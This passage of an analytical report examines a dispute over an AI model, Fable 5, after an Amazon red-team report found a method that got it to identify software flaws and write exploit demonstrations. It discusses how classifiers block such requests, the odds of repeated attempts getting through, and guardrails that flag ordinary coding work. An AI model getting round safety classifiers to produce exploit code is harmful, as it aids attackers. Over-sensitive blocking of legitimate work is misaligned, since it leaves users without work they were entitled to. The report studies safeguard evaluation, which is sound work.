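| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Weaker models that matched it |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of software flaws | "Many", including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them | All eight tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

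The company concluded that the method had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It called the case borderline because the method had elicited behaviour that fell inside the safety margin and involved only routine defensive work.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, gave the fullest outside account of Amazon's paper. She read it at Anthropic's request and says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. By her account, the researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, and people had to do several steps by hand. Moussouris argues that the model gave the kind of help defenders need and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse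 at repairing software.

Known and planted flaws are useful for testing a safeguard because the tester knows the right answers. Finding them provides little evidence that the model would find an unknown flaw in someone else's system. The manual steps also weaken any claim that Fable 5 carried out an attack by itself.

Nearly 150 security leaders also took Anthropic's side by signing an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Chinese ones, could reproduce the findings, as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports. Stamos had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, but Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed.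 The letter carries some weight because the signatories know what current models can do, but it does not amount to 150 separate checks of Amazon's result.

### What the comparison leaves open

Amazon's test was too easy to show what the method could achieve. All eight models passed the exploit test, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, so the test can't distinguish an attacker who has reached Mythos-level ability from one who hasn't. Anthropic showed that what Fable 5 produced was unremarkable, but that doesn't settle whether the same method would have worked on a harder problem.

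Mowshowitz gives the strongest version of this objection, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying thing is that it got out. He doesn't think the bear got out, and he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing flaws that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Someone who did not know where the flaws were would attack it using Fable 5 and Amazon's method, while others tried with the two weaker models.

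Two or three clear successes would be far more informative than a run of failures, because the weaker models had already failed on those flaws. Anthropic could supply suitable flaws from its own work with Mythos and publish the counts once the software's owners had fixed them. It may have run a similar test, since it says the method exposed no unique abilities, but it describes results only for the tasks in Amazon's report.

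Anthropic also does not say how many attempts each model got, whether each had the same tools and human help as Fable 5, or whether any of them reported flaws in repaired code. The last omission matters because results on repaired code completely changed the overall result of AISLE's test of small models. Five of the eight models in the exploit test were Anthropic's own, but the other three, two from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7, make it hard to argue that the company chose a flattering baseline.

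The description "routine defensive work" is also open to dispute. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk in its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, which are short programs that show a flaw is real. Defenders use these programs to confirm a repair, but attackers can also use them as a starting point for an attack. Without seeing the code, outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers should have stopped Fable 5 from writing it.

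Amazon has not published the paper, the prompts or its own assessment of how serious the finding was. After the restrictions ended, its cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. She believes the new version does not give adversaries significant new capabilities, but does not say whether the old one did. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells access to the model, so it had good reason to welcome the model back.

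On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the Amazon report did not invalidate its control argument. The named comparisons are specific, and Moussouris's description of the test fits them. But Anthropic was judging its own product weeks after filing to go public, and it had chosen the one outside expert who read the report. A second reader, chosen jointly with Amazon or the government, would have made the conclusion much easier to accept.

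### The new classifier

Anthropic considered the finding minor but trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The actual chance might be lower because repeated blocks can alert Anthropic's monitoring, or higher because the 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, not to variations on it.

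Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's retest. A blocked user can therefore probably still get what Amazon got, so the classifier does little about the outputs that alarmed the government. It reduces risk only if the method could have led Fable 5 to do something Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic's published tests leave that possibility open, so the classifier makes sense as a precaution.

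The new classifier flags legitimate users' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic has not said how much more often. After the model's return, Moussouris argued that oversensitive guardrails leave flaws in place for attackers to find. To assess the change, an evaluator would need the false alarm rates before and after it, measured on the same set of ordinary coding sessions.

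### How the restrictions ended

The government restored access to Mythos 5, the less protected model, first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, and did not mention Fable 5. This order is reasonable if the danger depends on who uses the model, since officials could check a list of institutions but not the general public.

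On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

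These conditions concern the company's behaviour. Lutnick did not publish a minimum block rate or any other result that Fable 5 had to achieve. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", an export control term for goods reaching the wrong people. Another developer facing a similar claim about its model could not tell from this what evidence to provide.

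Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a statement of its own. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of technical assessments, thought highly of the same safeguards that the government had found inadequate. The two positions are compatible if CAISI ran its tests after the order, or if the government thought even very strong safeguards were insufficient for so capable a model. The dates and results of CAISI's tests would show which explanation is correct.

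Later independent evidence favours Anthropic. FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models, and Fable 5 was one of the two that resisted. This is evidence for the safeguards in general, and FAR.AI probably tested the version with the new classifier, so the result doesn't show what Amazon's method could have done in June.

### Reporting channels after June

Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, as soon as it confirms their severity.

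Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so officials can test them independently. It will give government partners its threat reports before publication and earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It will also take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the president ordered on 2 June. Axios expects the clearinghouse to sort reports of jailbreaks as well, but questions whether the administration still has enough cybersecurity staff.

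Faster intake of reports would probably not have changed what happened in June by itself, because Amazon had told Anthropic about its finding directly. Anthropic and the government lacked a shared way to judge how serious the finding was, and Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google partly to provide one. Weaker models matched the findings, so Anthropic would presumably rate Amazon's report as informational only. If the government thought the method could produce more serious results, it would dispute that rating, and the two sides would still need a test on harder problems to settle the disagreement.

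The commitment to notify officials is more useful. A jailbreak report from the developer, with the transcripts and a comparison attached, gives officials more information than a phone call from another company's chief executive. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to report, and it has set no public deadline for confirming how severe one is.
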